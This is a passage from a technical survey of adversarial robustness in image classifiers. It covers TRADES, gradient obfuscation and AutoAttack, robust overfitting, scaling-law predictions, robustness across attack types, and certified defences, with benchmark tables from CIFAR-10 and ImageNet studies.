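The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. For the CIFAR-10 network above, the clean error was 12.7% and the boundary error at least 41.5%. Standard adversarial training penalizes both through a single loss. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives each its own term:

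L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the class probabilities on the clean and altered images. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an attack. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and state the second term more generally. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a related method, explains that TRADES uses the KL divergence when there are more than two classes.

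Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked image. The first term is about 0.11 and the KL divergence about 0.23. With β = 1, the second term makes up about two thirds of the loss. With β = 6, it makes up more than nine tenths, so training mostly reduces the gap between the two predictions, even though both already favor the correct class.

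Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy worsens as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. If all errors are equally harmful, the network with β = 5 makes fewer mistakes than the one with β = 1 only when attackers alter more than about 47% of the images. A high β therefore makes sense mainly where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range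 of β, probably because the task is easier.

The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The attack that maximises this term has to start slightly away from the original image x, because at x the two predictions the term compares are identical and the gradient is zero.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate how much computation adversarial training adds, measured in forward passes (single computations of the network's output). An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, including the gradient computation. A TRADES step with ten PGD steps takes about 27, of which 21 go to the attack, so each step needs about nine times as much computation. Larger networks and datasets multiply this further.

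### Obfuscated gradients and AutoAttack

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their larger TRADES network, trained with β = 6, against several attacks at the same budget. It kept 81.2% accuracy under their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, 61.4% under DeepFool and 56.4% under 1,000 steps of PGD. Only the lowest figure is of much use to a user, and it is still an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy at that budget, since a stronger attack could lower it.

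Weak attacks explain much of the early history of the field. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence deprives the attacker of a usable gradient but leaves the damaging alterations in place. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes:

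- *Shattered gradients:* the defence includes an operation without a useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values.
- *Stochastic gradients:* the defence randomizes the network or the image, so the gradient changes every time.
- *Exploding or vanishing gradients:* the defence passes the image through a long chain of network evaluations, and the gradient becomes huge or disappears along the way.

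Attackers can work around all three, for example by replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences whose robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under such attacks.

Gradients can also disappear without any special component. Multiplying a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it makes the probability of the top class round to 1. For a correctly classified image, the loss and its gradient then round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust.

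*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which guards against several of these failures by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every network, so a developer cannot accidentally weaken the test by tuning it badly.

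According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers tested it on more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure. *Auto-ART* also mentions later work in which TRADES masked gradients under certain settings, so adversarial training doesn't always prevent gradient masking.

A defence can defeat the particular attacks in a fixed, public test without being robust. RobustBench therefore excludes defences that merely obstruct gradient-based attacks, and it accepts results from attacks designed for a specific model. Researchers also use a checklist of five warning signs of this obstruction, known as gradient obfuscation. One sign is that a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a defence that adds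 random noise can pass the checklist even when most of its apparent robustness comes from obfuscation.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting. Late in training, their robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images, sometimes while clean test accuracy is still improving. The network has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly, which Mądry and colleagues show can require a much more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images to learn that boundary from.

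The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks on a separate set of images. Developers can also train on more images. Random crops and mirror images help a little, but they are altered copies of the same 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Image generators such as diffusion models can provide millions of new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on up to 100 million synthetic images, using nearly all of them only once. Matching that number of examples with the CIFAR-10 training set would take 2,000 passes through it. One of their later networks, trained on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones, reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The method they built on had set the previous record of 70.69% using both real and synthetic images.

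Synthetic data delays overfitting only if the images are good. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when they match. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven sets of images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Networks trained on the poorer sets overfitted sooner, presumably because they learned the generator's mistakes.

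Weight averaging works on the parameters instead of the data. During training, the program keeps a running average θ̄ of the parameters θ,

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ

and developers use θ̄ as the finished network. With τ = 0.995, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues chose, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. It smooths out changes that fit only the most recent batches. Their networks all used weight averaging together with synthetic data, so their results do not separate the two contributions.

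### Current results

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 in ℓ∞ has risen considerably since 2017, mostly without a loss of clean accuracy:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 56.43% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
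| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is the harder test, so the real improvement is somewhat larger than the table shows. MeanSparse modifies a network after training. The record-holding MeanSparse network has the same design as the network by Bartoldson and colleagues and almost the same clean accuracy, so the modification probably added about 1.5 percentage points of robust accuracy.

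Bunzel's VanillaBench, published in July 2026, includes no models newer than MeanSparse's year. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, about 1 and 6 points more than MeanSparse, without any adversarial training. The method randomizes its computations, so the evaluation used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. That is the right kind of test, but randomized defences have a poor record under attacks designed specifically for them. The paper offers its comparisons with other defences only as context, because the designs and exact attacks differ. The result is better treated as a promising claim than as a new record until other researchers have attacked the method directly.

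Much of the other recent work uses small networks without large synthetic datasets, and its figures are far lower. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a small residual network, where the established methods AWP and SOVR reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and about 25% on CIFAR-100. It ranks methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy. By that measure, a network with 95% clean and 36% robust accuracy would score about the same as one with 81% and 50%, although the two suit very different uses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to existing networks, which raised a ResNet-18's combined score over several attacks by 4.99 points with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

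### The loss of clean accuracy

A robust network's clean accuracy means little without the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel calculated the difference between the two for the 186 models in VanillaBench. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the robust networks fall below the best ordinary network of any kind and below an ordinary network with a matching design. The last column includes only exact matches.

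| Test | Models | Gap to best network | Gap to matched design | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The gap in clean accuracy between a robust network and the best network reflects differences in size, design and training data as well as the accuracy lost to robustness, so comparing matched networks is more useful. A typical matched network on CIFAR-10 has 96% clean accuracy. Losing 7.9 points would roughly triple its error rate, from 4% to 11.9%.

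Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but 94 of these matches are proxies, networks of a similar design whose ordinary accuracy someone had published. For instance, the proxy for a common 70-layer robust network is a narrower network with 40 layers. If the larger network would be more accurate than its proxy with ordinary training, the comparison understates how much accuracy is lost to robustness. This may explain why the most robust ℓ2 model appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its "ordinary" counterpart. On CIFAR-100, where 28 of 38 matches are proxies, leaving them out lowers the accuracy gap by 3.5 points, but the remaining ten models may not represent the rest.

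The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all its matches are exact, but even there the ordinary accuracies come from different publications and training procedures. For some designs, Bunzel used results from an older training procedure. A newer one gives higher accuracy, so using its results would widen the gap.

Recent robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy with ordinary networks. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust models still trail the best ordinary network by 13 percentage points on ImageNet, 21 on CIFAR-100 and about 6 on CIFAR-10.

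### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

More data and larger networks have produced most of the recent progress, so it is natural to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, it is

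loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28

E = 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Lower-quality images raise E and reduce the benefit of adding more of them.

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

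accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

With perfect synthetic images (F = 0), the floor is 0.48 and the highest possible accuracy is just under 90%. With the study's best generator (F = 1.65), the floor is 0.56, which limits accuracy to about 84%, short of the 90% plateau, even with unlimited computation.

They used the formula to choose efficient combinations of network and dataset size. Their most robust network has 366 million parameters and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It trained on a total of 500 million examples, which included some real photographs and 300 million different synthetic images, some of them repeated. For this network size and training data, the formula gives about 74% accuracy under the PGD attack used for the fit, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training compute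 as an earlier 267-million-parameter network that reached 70.69%.

Matching human performance, estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ floating-point operations, even with perfect synthetic images. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. According to the formula, the most efficient use of that computation would be to train a network with trillions of parameters on tens of trillions of images.

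The formula is well supported within the range of the experiments. It predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, and they used it to train better networks. The estimate for human-level robustness is less certain because 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times the compute of the largest training run used to fit the formula. When the formula is extrapolated that far, small errors in its exponents produce large errors in the estimate.

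The plateau is uncertain for other reasons. A second formula, which describes overfitting in more detail, has a floor of 0.52 and would put the plateau at about 87%. The straight line from loss to accuracy fits the observed results closely, but it cannot stay straight, because it gives accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34. All the runs used one dataset, one family of networks and one training method. MeanSparse has since improved on the 73.71% without a larger network. The extrapolation is good evidence that simply enlarging the 2024 method would be impractical, but much weaker evidence that no method can exceed 90%.

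### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because robust accuracy assumes that a change of at most 8/255 leaves the correct label intact. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered test images with which AutoAttack fooled their best network. The people classified about 64% correctly on average, about 25 percentage points less than for the clean versions. If these people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

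An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and some of them showed nothing recognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

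The study shows convincingly that some images in the benchmark no longer fit their labels, but its percentages are rough. All three human participants belonged to the research team. They also misclassified roughly a tenth of the clean images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. AutoAttack had optimized the changes to fool the network, and changes optimized to fool people could have done so more often. The 90% figure is therefore a doubtful measure of human robustness, and its agreement with the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence.

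Invalid images affect training as well. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which ten steps of PGD, the attack they used in training, turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to classify the image as a horse. Removing such images from training might help, but they did not test this.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

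Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Points are spread evenly along a line divided into strips of width ε, which alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%, with or without an attack. More data cannot remove the conflict, because the best clean classifier and the best robust classifier are different functions.

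The example depends on the classes lying so close together. If every two images from different classes were more than 2ε apart, their sets of allowed altered images would not overlap, and some classifier could label every clean and altered image correctly. The loss of clean accuracy would then come from the difficulty of learning that classifier with limited data, network size and training. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) summarizes related theoretical work. One study traces vulnerability to classifiers that are too simple for the task. Another, on linear regression, supports using unlabelled data to reduce robust error without increasing clean error.

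Results on CIFAR-10 support the second view for much of the original loss. Between 2017 and 2024, larger networks and synthetic data raised clean accuracy by about 6 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. If the trade-off is inherent, both could have risen this much only if the early networks were far from the best achievable combination. For a fixed network and dataset, the trade-off remains, as the effect of β shows.

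The invalid images give the first view some support. When a change within the budget makes a horse look like a dog, a robust classifier must label a dog-like image "horse". This lowers clean accuracy only if real photographs of dogs fall in the same region of image space, which the human study did not test. A smaller budget would reduce the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. The VanillaBench results fit this explanation, since clean accuracy falls least with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which Bunzel considers the weaker threat. They also fit the explanation that limited data and network size cause the loss, because weaker attacks are easier to learn to resist.

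## Why robustness to one attack type does not carry over to others

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of allowed changes to the input, S(x). An attacker who makes a different kind of change, such as moving pixels slightly instead of altering their values, can defeat the network almost completely. Part of the reason can be seen in a linear classifier, which is simple enough to analyze exactly.

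### A linear classifier under different attacks

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every input by up to ε, does best to move each one by the full ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. An ℓ2 attacker does best to change each input in proportion to its weight. The largest shifts in the score that they can cause are

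ℓ∞: ε · ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = Σᵢ |wᵢ|

ℓ2: ε · ‖w‖₂

Take 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, weights with ‖w‖₂ = 1, and the usual budgets:

| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | Largest shift, ℓ∞ (8/255) | Largest shift, ℓ2 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal, about 0.018 each | 55.4 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| One weight of 1, the rest zero | 1 | 0.031 | 0.5 |

An attack succeeds if it shifts the score by more than the score's distance from zero. For an image with a score of 1 under the equal weights, only the ℓ∞ attack succeeds. For an image with a score of 0.3 under the single weight, only the ℓ2 attack succeeds. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on the weights learned in training.

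Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours a small ‖w‖₁, and therefore putting the weight on few inputs. An ℓ1 attacker, whose budget limits the total size of its changes, can shift the score by up to ε times the largest single weight, so training against that attacker favours spreading the weight over many inputs.

### A provable trade-off

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks in one artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half. Each of the d weak features is random noise with a mean of yη and a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is only 0.036, so a single weak feature gives almost no information about y, but the sign of the sum of all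 the weak features equals y about 98% of the time.

The ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to 2η, enough to turn every weak feature's mean from yη into −yη. The ℓ1 attacker can make changes that total up to 2, enough to flip x₀. An input with x₀ = +1 and weak features that point to −1 could therefore be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. The two cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error of at least 50%, which is no better than always answering "+1".

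A second theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of an image. An attacker who rotates or shifts the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Both results depend on the artificial distribution and on budgets large enough to reverse the features. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data is much more complicated, and that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. With other settings of the same task, a classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, provided it is nonlinear. The theorems show how a trade-off can arise, but measuring its size for real images requires experiments.

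### Transfer to unforeseen attacks

An unforeseen attack is one that the developers did not use to design or train the defence. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks and another on ℓ∞ attacks, then tested both on 12 attack types. These included StAdv, which moves pixels slightly, and ReColor, which shifts colours. Eight of the 12 come from ImageNet-UA, a collection that includes simulated snow, elastic warping and texture-like Gabor noise.

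| Attack | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.38% | 50.98% |
| StAdv | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| ReColor | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| Gabor | 66.93% | 68.94% |
| Snow | 24.59% | 36.79% |
| Pixel | 14.99% | 20.57% |
| JPEG | 64.22% | 54.02% |
| Elastic | 45.13% | 51.00% |
| Wood | 70.85% | 64.24% |
| Glitch | 80.30% | 75.94% |
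| Kaleidoscope | 30.08% | 39.44% |
| Average of the 12 | 44.25% | 48.66% |
| Union of the 12 | 0.10% | 1.31% |

An image counts towards union accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The ℓ2-trained network does so for one image in a thousand. Its accuracy is below 1% even under StAdv alone, an attack that slightly warps the image. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by half a pixel changes the pixel values along it by about 0.5, sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget, although a person barely notices. Training within a small norm budget does not expose a network to such changes.

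Robustness does seem to transfer to several other attacks. The ℓ2-trained network keeps between 64% and 80% accuracy under the JPEG, Gabor, Wood and Glitch attacks, close to or above its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞-trained network does better under ℓ2 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks, presumably because the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is weaker. But the comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so some of the high accuracies may reflect weak attacks.

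Robustness is most likely to transfer between two attacks when they search the same set of changes by different methods. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested models that predict whether borrowers will repay a loan. Models trained on the one-step FGSM attack and models trained on PGD performed almost identically on each other's attacks. But Mądry and colleagues' image networks trained on large FGSM changes had no robustness to PGD. The credit results also call for some caution, because logistic regression scored about 0.947 on a standard ranking measure when trained and tested on attacked data, but only 0.904 when trained and tested on clean data. Attacks should make the task harder, so these may have left traces that reveal the label.

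### The worst case in MultiRobustBench

A larger comparison from 2023 looked for the weakest point of 16 published CIFAR-10 defences. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, used nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark divides a network's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that very attack:

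ratio = 100 × accuracy of the defence / accuracy of the specialist

The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Dai, Xiang and colleagues later described the worst-case figure as 3.3% robustness in a position paper, which slightly overstates the accuracy. The ratio is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so if the specialist has 60% accuracy, a ratio of 3.3 means about 2%. Even with a perfect specialist, the accuracy would be 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

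A minimum over 180 attacks is the relevant measure for a system whose attackers can choose their method, though it is harsh because one weakness decides the result. Elastic warping and StAdv, which both move pixels, were generally the hardest attacks to resist. The best average ratio that any defence achieved across attack strengths was 38.48 for elastic warping and 50.35 for StAdv.

More data and longer training raise accuracy under a single known attack, but they did not help in the worst case. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues added a million synthetic images to one method and raised its average ratio to 69.14, higher than any on the leaderboard, but its worst-case ratio hardly changed. Longer training raised the average ratio and lowered the worst-case ratio, mainly because of elastic attacks.

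The 2023 result still seems to describe the field fairly well. *Auto-ART*, published in April 2026, cites it without reporting a better worst case on the same attacks. In the 2025 experiments by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, the best network trained on a single attack type reached a union accuracy of 8.36% over the 12 attacks. Both the 2023 and 2025 figures are below chance, but comparing them doesn't measure progress because they use different attacks and scales.

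### Training on several known attacks

If developers know which attacks to expect, they can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. For each training image, the program runs every attack Aₖ and computes the loss on each altered version. AVG training minimizes the mean of the n losses, and MAX training minimizes only the largest:

AVG: (1/n) Σₖ L(f(Aₖ(x)), y)

MAX: maxₖ L(f(Aₖ(x)), y)

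MAX corresponds directly to union accuracy, because it assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging attack for each image. On CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1, the results were:

| Training | Union accuracy | Average over the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| AVG | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| MAX | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 68.6% |

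The last row assumes a single network that is as robust to each attack as the network trained only on that attack. MAX fell five points short of that in union accuracy, so training on both attacks recovered most of the robustness. Transfer was also uneven, since the ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks while the ℓ∞-trained network was weak under ℓ1 attacks.

Averages can hide that weakness. The ℓ∞-trained network has an average accuracy of 44.9% but a union accuracy of only 16.4%. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy, so readers need to check the definition before comparing papers. Comparisons also depend on the attack budgets. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at two sets of budgets, one allowing ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 and the other allowing changes four times as large, 8/255.

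Training on more attack types takes longer and lowers accuracy on clean images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared training methods on four attacks (ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor). Random training uses one randomly chosen attack for each batch of images. The training hours cover the time taken to reach the best version of each network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average of four | Union of four | Hours |
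|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 91.17% | 36.28% | 1.24% | 8.7 |
| Random | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
| AVG | 87.77% | 54.5% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| MAX | 84.3% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |

MAX took seven times as long as training on ℓ2 alone and lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Random training nearly matched AVG in about a quarter of the time. The three methods that used all four attacks nearly tied on the average, and MAX had an advantage only on the union.

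Training on more attacks does not remove the trade-off. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks on norm-bounded attacks together with 18 "semantic" ones. Giving the norm-bounded attacks more weight shifted robustness toward them and away from the semantic attacks, while overall robust accuracy stayed about the same.

Training on several attacks can also fail in a way that gradient-based tests miss. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks against MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black (value zero). The networks learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold of about ε, which defeats ℓ∞ attacks on the black pixels. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so the networks looked robust to gradient-based ℓ1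 and ℓ2 attacks. Gradient-free attacks reduced one such network's accuracy to 52%.

Union accuracy also covers only attackers who use one attack at a time. Tramèr and Boneh combined two attacks by giving a share β of the budget to one and 1 − β to the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes gains nothing. With the equal weights from the earlier example, splitting the budget evenly moves the score by at most 1.12, halfway between 0.5 and 1.74. But mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of a MAX-trained CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%, even though the networks had been trained on both kinds of change.

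### Preparing for unknown attacks

Developers cannot train a network on attacks that nobody has invented, but they can try to train it on a broader set of changes. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance with LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network represents two images. The idea is that many attacks a person would barely notice, whatever their type, should lie within a small LPIPS distance of the original image. On MultiRobustBench, this method had a worst-case ratio of 3.04, and adding variation regularization raised it to the record of 3.30. Both networks classified only about 72% of clean images correctly, compared with 92% for a network in the same comparison that was trained on ℓ2 attacks with extra synthetic data.

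Variation regularization adds a penalty to the training loss for the largest difference between the logits of any two allowed versions of an image. With h(x) for the logits, the penalty is

max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues propose a close relative, adversarial ℓ2 regularization, which measures the distance from the clean image's logits instead:

max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

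If a network's loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the logits, a theorem limits how much the loss can differ between two attacks. The difference is at most a constant times the sum of the average logit distances that the two attacks can cause, plus a sampling error. Training can directly reduce the distance for the known attack, but the theorem does not guarantee that the distance for the unknown attack will also shrink, so this has to be tested experimentally.

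The next table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. In the "noise" rows, the penalty uses a randomly altered image instead of the worst one found by a search, which makes training faster.

| Training | Clean | Attack used in training | StAdv | ReColor | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 with variation regularization | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.99% | 5.40% |
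| ℓ2 with uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 60.22% | 6.23% |
| ℓ∞ | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ with variation regularization | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 62.12% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞ with uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 70.00% | 8.36% |

Variation regularization preserves robustness to the training attack and lowers clean accuracy by one to three points. Noise helps more against StAdv and ReColor than variation regularization does, but it lowers the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy by ten points under the training attack and by more than seven on clean images. Every method raises accuracy against the union of attacks, though not to a useful level.

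With a stronger version of adversarial ℓ2 regularization, a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks reached 48.23% accuracy under StAdv and a union accuracy of 31.27% over the four attacks in the earlier comparison. This union accuracy is about as high as that of AVG training on all four, with slightly better clean accuracy and a third of the training time. The StAdv test used 20 optimization steps. Tests with gradient-free attacks would make the result more convincing, because the MNIST networks also appeared robust in gradient-based tests. Regularization can also help when developers later fine-tune a network on newly discovered attacks.

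### Certificates for a single norm

Proofs have the same limited scope. Randomized smoothing, a common way to certify large networks, adds random noise to an image many times and predicts the class that the network gives most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network names the winning class with a probability of at least p, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

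can alter the prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64, more than the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

An ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. The same certificate, which covers ℓ2 changes of length up to R, therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that limit is about 3/255, well below 8/255. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 0.4/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store.

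In randomized smoothing, the noise that gives the best certificates depends on the norm. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) note in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that uniform noise gives the best results for ℓ1 but poor ones for ℓ2, and that the reverse is true of Gaussian noise. They also summarize impossibility results for ℓₚ norms with large p, including ℓ∞. With standard smoothing that keeps high clean accuracy, the certified radius can scale no faster than d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the input dimension. For ℓ∞, this limit is 1/√d.

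That limit applies to certificates that use only the probability p. Mohapatra and colleagues also estimate the gradient of the smoothed network, which shows the directions in which the prediction is safer. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this considerably enlarged the certified radii for ℓ1 changes and for ℓ2 changes to a single colour channel, with smaller gains for general ℓ2 changes. The gradient recovers only part of the safe region, but in theory, knowing all the higher derivatives as well would recover almost all of it.

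Dai, Xiang and colleagues note that researchers have also developed certificates for unions of ℓₚ budgets, for patches and for geometric transformations. Each certificate covers only the changes specified in its proof, so an ℓ2 certificate does not guarantee robustness to a StAdv change whose ℓ2 norm exceeds the certified radius.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Making a network robust to more changes does not always improve it, because some of the added changes may alter the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two failures. A network can be overly sensitive, changing its prediction when the correct label stays the same, as under all the attacks above, or overly invariant, keeping its prediction when the correct label changes.

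The two failures trade off against each other whenever the distance measure does not match human perception. For example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding faint noise to the whole picture. A network that is robust to every change of that size has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, while a network that is robust only to smaller changes may misclassify the noisy image. A distance measure without this defect would place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Such a measure could be used to classify images by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself.

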